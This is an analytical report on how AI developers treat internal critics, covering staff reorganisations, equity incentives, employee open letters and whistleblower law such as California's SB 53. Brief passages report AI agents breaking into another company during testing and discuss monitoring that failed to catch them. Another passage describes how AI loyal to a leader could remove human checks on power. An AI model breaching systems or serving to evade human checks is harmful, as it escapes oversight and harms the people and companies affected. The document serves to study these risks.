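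Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a memo to staff that he wanted the July merger to give safety "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". A team that first sees a model a week before release can do little except approve it or cause an expensive delay, whereas a researcher involved in designing the model can change it more easily. Critics reply that a safety team that reports to the head of research is less independent and has less power to block a product. A company could keep the advantages of both early involvement and independence by placing safety researchers in the product teams while a separate group retained the power to stop a release.

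OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company revealed the Hugging Face breach. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this to The Next Web. The leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides accept that separate people now handle separate risks, and they mainly disagree about whether to call that a team.

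Nobody appears to have lost a job in the Preparedness change, and the team's former head stayed to work on AI that improves itself. In early August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company considered critical, so somebody there could evidently still delay a product. But when a named team is responsible for that judgement, employees know where to take a warning, and investigators later know whom to question. Once the responsibility is divided, a warning that concerns several kinds of risk may not clearly be anyone's job to handle.

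Even if each reorganisation was sensible, five in about two years also did harm, because researchers who have to explain their concerns to a new manager every few months lose time and allies. The Financial Times found that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff. But companies growing as fast as OpenAI often reorganise everything, so the table alone does not show that managers meant to weaken safety work.

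### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Casar and his colleagues described this exchange in their October letter, citing The New York Times. They added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered Casar on 31 August.

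This case bears more directly on accountability than the dismissals do. As far as anyone has reported, nobody punished the two employees. They identified a problem, took it to people with the authority to fix it and got an answer. But no outside forum, in Bovens's sense, knew about the executives' choice, so nobody outside the company could ask them to justify it until after the harm.

The warning looks well founded in hindsight. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events with its new monitoring systems, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests, but does not quite prove, that better monitoring could have given the company time to act, because engineers who already know what an attack looked like can build a monitor that catches it. It would be more useful to know how many false alarms the same monitor would raise on an ordinary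 day.

It is also unclear how the warning looked at the time. Suppose executives receive 20 warnings a year that a test is inadequate, and 19 turn out not to matter. They would be wrong to ignore all 20, but they could not have known which one mattered. The executives' reported reply still counts against them because it was about the release schedule, not whether the employees were right.

OpenAI later accepted a delay and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the lawmakers' letter. By then the agents had broken into another company.

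### Anonymous disclosures

Some critics stay anonymous. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's case collection includes the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, in which 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to raise concerns publicly. Six of them signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter came soon after the public learned of OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline for employees.

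A month later The Washington Post reported that OpenAI employees thought the company had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. Anonymous whistleblowers had also complained about the company to the SEC. Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, then wrote to Altman. According to the Whistleblowers Blog, they asked about the safety warnings and about agreements that might stop employees from contacting regulators.

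The employees who spoke anonymously prompted questions from the Senate within weeks, about as quickly as politicians responded to Coxon and the three dismissed researchers. But OpenAI could answer that it had cut no corners, and because the employees were anonymous, no named witness was available to describe which test had been shortened. Outsiders also cannot find out what happened to these employees, or whether anonymity protected them.

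### Critics who do not appear in the record

There is no count of critics at AI developers who stayed, won promotion or persuaded their managers. Nobody can calculate how often these companies retaliate against critics, because the cases above include only some instances of retaliation and the total number of critics is unknown.

Suppose 100 employees at each of two companies object to an unsafe plan in the same year. At the first company, managers accept 60 of the objections and explain their reasons to 38 other employees, who stay, while the remaining two resign in public. At the second, managers accept none, 70 people give up and stay, 28 leave without comment, and two resign in public. A newspaper reader would see two angry resignations at each company and might think the companies equally bad.

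Successful objections are especially hard for outsiders to see. Before OpenAI delayed its model in August 2026, employees had presumably measured the model's hacking abilities and told managers what they found. They may also have had to argue for the delay. If so, they were internal critics who succeeded, though nobody outside the company knows who they are.

The record also omits critics who left quietly, those who signed agreements not to criticise the company, and those who decided that speaking out was not worth the risk. A complete count could make AI developers look better or worse than the famous cases do.

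Most of the known cases come from OpenAI. It may treat critics worse than its rivals do, but journalists have also watched it most closely since it released ChatGPT, and a dismissal there makes headlines that the same dismissal elsewhere might not. None of the cases comes from a Chinese developer, although Chinese developers build some of the strongest openly available models. The lack of known cases does not show that their employees have nothing to object to.

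## How incentives at AI developers differ from those elsewhere

Most research on internal critics has been done in banks, hospitals, government agencies and large listed companies. Its findings about why employees stay silent probably apply well to AI developers, because engineers there can also fear being called troublemakers or assume that a specialist knows better. Findings that depend on pay, job prospects or the kind of wrongdoing need more care, because frontier AI developers are unusual in all three.

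### Wealth held in shares

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. At least 400 early hires held $100 million or more, while some recent recruits may have owned nothing yet.

Whistleblowers in other industries mostly risk their wages. An Anthropic employee with the average shareholding would also lose $440,000 if her disclosure lowered the share price by 1%. She would lose this money even if nobody retaliated against her, so laws against retaliation cannot remove this reason for silence. She would lose the same amount if she resigned before speaking out.

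But wealth also makes people harder to frighten. Kenny and colleagues put the average cost of whistleblowing at about £217,000 for the people they surveyed, most of whom had lost their jobs. An employee who sold a tenth of a $44 million holding would have $4.4 million before tax, enough to live on for years without a salary. Shares therefore discourage criticism most when they are worth a lot but the employee cannot sell them.

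Rewards for whistleblowers are likely to matter less at AI developers than in healthcare. Excluding the largest award, the SEC's 2023 awards averaged about $4.8 million per recipient. That would change a nurse's life, but it is about a ninth of the average holding at Anthropic.

Unvested shares are a more direct reason to stay, because employees who resign usually lose them. Jacob Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he stood to lose money if investors believed his accusation that both companies were gambling with people's lives.

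### What Anthropic's listing changed

A private company can put pressure on departing employees by excluding them from share sales, as OpenAI threatened to do. Once a company is listed, they can sell their vested shares to anyone, subject to the terms of the offering.

Under those terms, according to Fore, Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the first release covered up to 315 million shares held by staff, former staff, consultants, officers and directors. These were worth about $26 billion at the offer price of $83.

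The listing makes leaving cheaper only for people whose shares have vested. Unlike vesting, the sale restrictions give an employee no reason to stay, because they bind former employees too, but they do give her a reason to put off criticising the company until she has sold. If she has $10 million in vested shares and sells a tenth, a 5% fall in the price costs her $450,000. If she waits until she has sold 45%, the same fall costs her $275,000. A three-month delay may make a warning useless if it concerns a model that the company is about to release.

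The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reports that Anthropic considered making ordinary staff sell their shares through preset trading plans. These plans fix sales in advance, which protects employees from accusations of insider trading. They would also prevent a critic from selling her shares just before she spoke out.

A stock market listing may also strengthen a critic's threat to resign, because managers own shares too and investors can react to a public resignation within minutes. This gives managers more reason to listen to her, but also more reason to stop her from speaking.

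### Few employers, all of them hiring

An AI researcher who resigns can often find similar work immediately. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, of the researchers and engineers who left Google's AI laboratory over the previous year, Anthropic hired 25%, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. Few civil servants have so many similar employers available, so selective exit may be more common at AI developers than the modest evidence from government suggests.

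Staff moves between AI developers are consistent with that suspicion but don't prove it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. They may have been attracted by Anthropic's reputation for caution or by its shares. Staff at Google DeepMind told Nolan that rivals' stock was one reason for recent departures there. Neither set of figures measures how worried the people who left were about safety.

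The job market for AI researchers is small enough that every employer could hear about a researcher's bad reputation. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies that invest in one another, buy each other's services and hire from the same small pool. A researcher who publicly attacks one developer may later apply to another that it has invested in.

Competition for talent should protect many critics. A company that badly needs a researcher will probably forgive her for calling a rival careless, and may even welcome it. Jan Leike continued to criticise OpenAI after he moved to Anthropic. This protection is weaker for someone who thinks every leading company is moving too fast, because her criticism would also apply to her next employer. It is also weaker where contracts temporarily bar departing employees from joining a competitor, and Fortune reports that some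 AI companies have used strict terms of this kind.

### Secrecy with good reasons behind it

AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than most companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) warns that the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could threaten national security. Letting outsiders check a company's safety practices adds to the danger. The paper cites a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020.

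Rules that keep research from competitors can also hide faults. Google DeepMind tightened its internal review of research papers and delayed some by six months to stop competitors from benefiting. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that this made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products. Publishing had been an ordinary way for researchers to report that something did not work without accusing anybody of wrongdoing.

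AI developers resemble intelligence agencies more than hospitals. Secrecy makes their insiders more valuable but limits what they can safely say. A nurse can describe an understaffed ward without naming a patient, but a researcher may be unable to explain why a model is dangerous without revealing how it works. The 2024 Right to Warn letter, quoted by The Hill, complained that confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

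Vetted outside reviewers could ease the conflict. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, but warn that employees may also censor themselves, for example if they think their managers will read the reviewer's notes.

### Risks that nobody can yet confirm

Someone who reports fraud can point to evidence such as false invoices, but a critic of an AI developer may have nothing similar to show. Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners in future, a prediction no investigator could yet confirm.

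The research on fraud applies to narrower allegations, such as a claim that a company reported a safety test it never ran. The Columbia disaster is a better guide for predictions of harm, because an AI researcher has the same reasons to doubt herself as Rocha's team had. She may also hear respected colleagues disagree about whether the danger exists.

Uncertainty therefore discourages formal reports, but it may make open argument safer. In the Australian research, the strongest predictor of whether whistleblowers were treated badly was the seniority of the accused. An employee can make a prediction about the next decade without accusing any particular manager, so a company can tolerate it more easily than an allegation that its head of testing lied.

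### Staff who came for the mission

Some AI developers recruit people who are already worried about AI. Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). One candidate admitted that they would not be happy.

This should give AI developers more internal critics than banks have. But such recruits may also trust managers who seem to share their aims, and so excuse conduct they would condemn elsewhere.

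Interviews are a weak way to find such people. Some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, and a coach can easily teach someone to answer a question about money. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern that new staff are joining for the money.

Rapid growth makes the problem worse. Nolan reports that the number of researchers and engineers at Anthropic has grown by about 152% a year. At that rate, at least 60% of them have been there for less than a year. Employees who joined when the company was small and its shares were worth little can therefore become a minority even if none of them leave.

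### Letters signed by many employees

Signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues suits these conditions. It requires no secret documents, and an employer that needs its staff cannot easily punish them all. Three letters had very different aims:

| Letter | Who signed | What they wanted | Where management stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees | Google to stop helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage | It had agreed to the work |
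| Altman's return, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees | The board to reinstate him and resign | Senior managers signed too |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 employees of several companies on the first day | The US government to help build tools for slowing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The Maven protest is the clearest case of employees changing a management decision. About a dozen people resigned, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Only about one in twenty of the parent company's staff signed the protest letter, but they were asking Google to drop a single contract that was tiny compared with its other business. Other contractors later took on the work, and Google removed the weapons pledge in 2025.

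A company that refuses military work may lose it to a rival. Employees seem to have learned from this and organised across companies. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a joint letter urging their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. If staff at every likely replacement object together, managers can no longer say that refusing would achieve nothing.

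In 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors left. In Bovens's terms, the board was a forum that had judged an executive and imposed a consequence. The employees used their power against this oversight and helped to reverse the decision.

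Money may have influenced the OpenAI employees who signed the letter threatening to quit over Sam Altman's firing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that investors valued the company at $90 billion by then, and that employees were about to get a chance to sell shares. Even those who privately agreed with the board had good reason to sign, since the few who refused would have stood out. The employees also had a serious case, because the board had told them very little about its reasons, and a law firm that later reviewed the events concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But their threat would have worked just as well if the board had been right.

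"Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to slow AI development if this ever became necessary. Senior executives were among the signatories, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so the letter did not set employees against their managers. Nobody threatened to resign. The request went to the government because no company felt able to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

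The letter is therefore weak evidence that employees could restrain a company that disagreed with them. It may still have helped by showing worried researchers how many colleagues shared their concern. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the first day's public list, lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees that summer, so at most about a fifth of them had signed. Nearly a quarter of all signatories (267) stayed anonymous. Some may have feared their employers even on this subject, though others may only have wanted to avoid strangers' attention online.

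Anthropic has since given its employees a formal vote. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses most of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and other employees receive special shares that carry votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees could use this power to defeat an overseer, as OpenAI's staff did, or to protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders.

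### Whether automation removes the check

All the employee pressure described so far depends on the employer needing its staff. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could end that need. Today, a leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems loyal only to the leader could do those jobs, the leader would no longer have to persuade people to cooperate.

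A milder version of the argument about coups applies to AI companies. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers that needs 600 to keep its work going would have to stop if 401 refused to work. If AI then allowed 100 people to do the same work, stopping it would take 901 refusals, and managers could ignore a protest by half the staff.

If the laboratory later cut its staff to 150, only 51 would have to refuse, so each remaining researcher would have more power than before. Automation would therefore weaken critics most before the cuts, while the laboratory had more staff than it needed. It would still weaken them afterwards, because managers would choose whom to keep and could choose people who had never objected.

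AI already does a lot of the work at AI developers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) quotes Amodei's prediction that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" if staff cannot check code as fast as its model Claude writes it. Mowshowitz takes the company's stock-market filing to mean that automating AI research is its core business plan.

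The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of employees' leverage, because a researcher who tells an AI agent what to write can still refuse to do so. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes two more useful measures: how autonomously agents carry out research tasks, and what they can use without human approval, starting with computing power for experiments of their own choosing. If agents could choose and run most of a company's experiments, a walkout by its researchers would do much less damage.

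Hiring is the best evidence against the argument so far. Nolan reports that the number of researchers and engineers at OpenAI has grown by about 97% a year, and that Anthropic's has grown even faster. Companies probably wouldn't pay so much to compete for researchers they could do without. But a company can hire more people overall while any given hundred of them become easier to replace. According to Axios, some researchers worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over more of the work, which gives them a reason to earn as much as they can now and avoid trouble.

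The need for human review could also preserve employees' power. If nothing can go ahead until a person has reviewed it, a few reviewers who refuse to approve a model can hold up the whole company. This works only as long as managers insist on human review, and a company that is falling behind its competitors will be tempted to let AI systems review each other. The concern that employees will lose power also assumes that AI systems will do whatever managers ask. A system that refused harmful instructions could act as a check on managers, unless the company trained it not to refuse.

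Employees may lose their understanding of the work before they lose their leverage over their employer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to notice errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* says that researchers are already becoming less able and less willing to take ownership of work that models drive. An employee in that position might be free to speak and impossible to replace, but not know that anything was wrong.

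## Laws and company policies for critics at AI developers

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law. They offer much less protection to an AI researcher who believes her company is about to release a dangerous model, because the release may be legal.

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies complained about this gap. They wrote that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

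1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies or the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

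The fourth principle is the most controversial because it would sometimes excuse releasing secrets. The signatories accepted that employees should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists, and should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily. But they did not say who should judge whether a process is adequate, and a company and its critics will often disagree about that.

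### California's SB 53

California partly closed the gap in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have extra duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, identified OpenAI as the only publicly known large developer in January 2026. More companies have probably qualified since, as they have trained bigger models.

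An older California law protects any employee who reports illegality, including violations of SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and prohibits them from making materially false statements about those risks. Employees can therefore report a large developer that releases a model without following its own framework.

Only "covered employees" have protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The statute, as published by FindLaw, defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI says this could mean only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. It says the definition could also include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger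 may have no protection. Contractors generally have none, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

The danger must also involve a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

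LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify under California's law, and a risk of hundreds of deaths at different times might not either. A Californian researcher needs only "reasonable cause" for her belief, but she may be confident that a model is dangerous without knowing whether it would hurt 20 people or 2,000. New York, by contrast, protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

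Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect them if they go to a journalist, a charity or an outside evaluator, even if the danger is urgent.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, excluding anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. This makes it harder for middle managers to keep a warning from the board. But LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who made a report, which could be easy if only a few dozen people can use the channel. An employee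 can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her report. She could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her manager finds out and punishes her.

The test for retaliation and the standards of proof resemble those in Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees. According to the text on FindLaw, a court can also grant a temporary order as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. Such an order could help a dismissed researcher within months, whereas Trevor Murray has spent years on his case.

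The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. LawAI thinks employee lawsuits may deter companies more.

SB 53 gives the public little direct information about what goes wrong. Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A covered employee's warning about a danger that breaks no law goes to the attorney general instead, who has no clear mandate to intervene. SB 53 may therefore protect a researcher for giving a warning that the attorney general cannot act on.

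### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, explain that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and does not restrict protection to safety staff. Employees could report to a manager, a regulator, the US attorney general or any member of Congress.

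An employee who won a retaliation claim could get her job back, with double back pay, interest and compensation that includes her legal costs. She would have at least six years to bring the claim, compared with 180 days for a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. The company could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish a protected disclosure, or force her claim into private arbitration.

However, the bill protects a warning about a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law contains this condition, and that the bill does not define an appropriate response. The condition might encourage employees to let a company fix a problem first, but a company could also use it to defend almost any reply. For example, OpenAI could argue that it had responded to the two employees who warned about poor monitoring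 simply because executives answered them.

Congress has been slow to act on the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that the bill was still in that committee, with six cosponsors, in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections a better chance of a vote. Both versions were still proposals in August, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

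### Newer federal bills

A draft of the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the bill could override state laws on frontier developers. If it overrode SB 53, employees in California might gain federal protection but lose the published frameworks they can now hold their companies to.

On 9 October 2026, three members of the House introduced another bill, which would cover companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at their current or former workplace, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). This could help employees of AI developers, since the FTC had just begun to investigate safety practices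 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

In December 2026 Congress also had three broader bills before it: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The bills could make employees' warnings more useful, because employees could take them to an official with technical staff and the power to stop a release. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

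### European law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarises the directive for staff in Europe and lists the people it covers, including contractors, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders, volunteers and people who help someone else to report.

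The directive also protects some people who go public, including through the media or a civil society organisation. They must have already reported the problem without getting appropriate action in time, or reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They may also qualify if they reasonably believe that telling the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This protection is close to the fourth principle in the Right to Warn letter, although the signatories asked companies to accept that principle voluntarily.

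European law shares the main weakness of American law, because the directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers in general. Some countries go further, including Ireland, where the law also covers actions that endanger health, safety or the environment.

| | SB 53 and California's older law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, applicants, suppliers and others |
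| Lawful dangers | Catastrophic ones, reported by safety staff | Substantial and specific ones, if the company responded badly | Not in general |
| Recipients | Managers and government | Managers, government and Congress | Managers and national or EU authorities |
| Public disclosure | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | Protected in limited cases |

### How the law applies to the OpenAI dismissals

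These rules would probably not have protected Balesni, Korbak and Wang from dismissal for talking to outside safety groups. Soon after OpenAI dismissed them, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes him as saying that he knew of no law that covered disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that the law probably should not cover them. Bullock did not conclude that the dismissals were right, because he did not yet know what the three had shared.

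Bullock's reading matches the text of SB 53. But the researchers might have a claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. For example, if one of them told a manager that the company was ignoring its published framework, the law protected that report whether or not he had also spoken to METR. He would still have to link the report to his dismissal. A general campaign for models that outsiders can scrutinise would probably not be specific enough to qualify for protection.

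OpenAI's policy, which it had revised nine months earlier, lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and improper system access as misconduct. This supports the company if the researchers broke these rules and it enforces them equally. It does not rebut Korbak's claim that talking to METR was his job. His dispute with OpenAI is mostly about how much it had authorised him to share, which whistleblower law does not settle.

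The federal bill would not have changed much, because it also protects only reports inside the company or to government. Under the European directive, a researcher who told a private group about a breach of EU law would have to meet the conditions for going public to be protected.

### Whether the law should protect disclosures to safety groups

The argument for Bullock's view is strong. A private group has no public duty to act on what it learns, may protect secrets poorly, and may have its own political aims. If the law protected disclosures to any organisation that called itself a safety group, a company could hardly stop employees from giving its designs to outsiders.

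The case for wider coverage is that outside experts may understand a warning better than the officials who receive it. LawAI says that California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services need access to specialised expertise to evaluate AI risks. A researcher with a puzzling test result might get a useful answer from METR in an afternoon. If METR found the result harmless, she could drop her concern. Otherwise, she could go to the government with better evidence. This would especially help people who keep quiet because they doubt their own judgement, as some of NASA's engineers did before the Columbia disaster.

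Outside evaluators also need protection. Gitau and colleagues give the example of a researcher at an outside testing organisation who might discover that a developer had published only the favourable results. Because she does not work for the developer, the federal bill might not protect her if she reported this, and the developer could cut off her access to its models. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a private AI system or safety information under a written agreement.

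A law could protect employees who contact evaluators, but only if the evaluators meet security standards and the information is about risks and test results. Under such a rule, Korbak could safely have discussed the Hugging Face breach with METR, but an employee who passed on the design of OpenAI's Astra model would have had no protection. Information about risks would sometimes be hard to separate from information about design, because a model's design can be what makes it dangerous.

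### Company reporting policies

Companies can promise their employees more than the law requires. OpenAI's policy is much broader than SB 53, because it covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. It applies to contractors and interns as well as employees. It also says staff can always report to outside authorities, including Congress and the California attorney general, without telling the company first.

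OpenAI staff can report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line, which lets the company reply without learning who they are. According to the policy, the company cannot access the metadata that would identify them. But the contents of a report may still identify its author, for example if it describes a test that only four people ran.

The investigators are less independent, because OpenAI's own compliance, employee relations, legal or security staff handle allegations of misconduct, then report to a manager to agree on the outcome. AIWI criticises the unclear separation between the people who handle reports and the company's lawyers, HR staff and executives. This matters in disputes like the one over the three researchers, where the security team may have investigated the employee who is now complaining of retaliation.

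OpenAI does not treat reviews of AI safety concerns as formal investigations. Under its policy, a review aims to find out whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. A reviewer could therefore close a case after concluding that the proper executives had made an informed decision, even if that decision was reckless. The policy allows the compliance team to pass a concern to senior leaders or a board committee but does not require this.

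OpenAI's policy describes no appeal for an employee who disagrees with the result of a review, and warns that some people will not be completely satisfied. OpenAI promises to tell someone who raises a safety concern when the review has ended, but the policy does not mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for covered employees. OpenAI may provide these updates under a separate procedure.

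In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) also said that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden, apart from legally protected disclosures, because the technology is important to national security. This rule is sensible for a model's weights, but less helpful to a researcher who wants to warn anyone other than the government about a danger she cannot explain without describing how the model works.

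Outsiders can make these criticisms because OpenAI published its policy. As of January 2026 it was the only major AI company to have published one in full, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared some details and promised to publish the rest. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published theirs.

The AI Safety Index, produced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, also scores companies on whether they state that their secrecy agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google received 7, and the other five companies received 0. These scores reflect public commitments and do not show how companies or their managers treat critics in practice.

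### What reforms would achieve

The main proposals would weaken different premises of the argument that organisations lose their critics. The table lists the one that each would weaken most.

| Proposal | Premise it would weaken | Likely cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| Larger fines for retaliation | 2: employers often punish those who speak | Very low |
| Rewards for reports to government | 3: the law seldom restores what employees lost | Low |
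| A government AI whistleblower office | 4: other employees learn to keep quiet | Moderate |
| Protected contact with outside evaluators | 1: outsiders lack information that insiders have | High without strict limits |
| Protection for vested equity and a ban on silencing terms | 6: employers shape departures so that leavers say little | Very low |

Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. A company with revenue of $500 million could face a fine of $5 million, 500 times California's current maximum. They also propose a legal presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise. The presumption would help employees whose managers conceal their motives. It would also give someone who expects to lose her job a reason to file a weak report first.

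Whistleblower rewards might achieve less at AI developers than they have against healthcare fraud. SB 53 caps penalties for breaches of its safety rules at $1 million per violation. A whistleblower who received 30% of that, the largest share the SEC pays, would get $300,000. An Anthropic employee with the average shareholding would lose more than that if her report lowered the share price by 1%. Reporting a lawful danger would earn her nothing, because there would be no penalty to share. Rewards for reports to government would add little security risk, although they might tempt some employees to copy more documents than they need.

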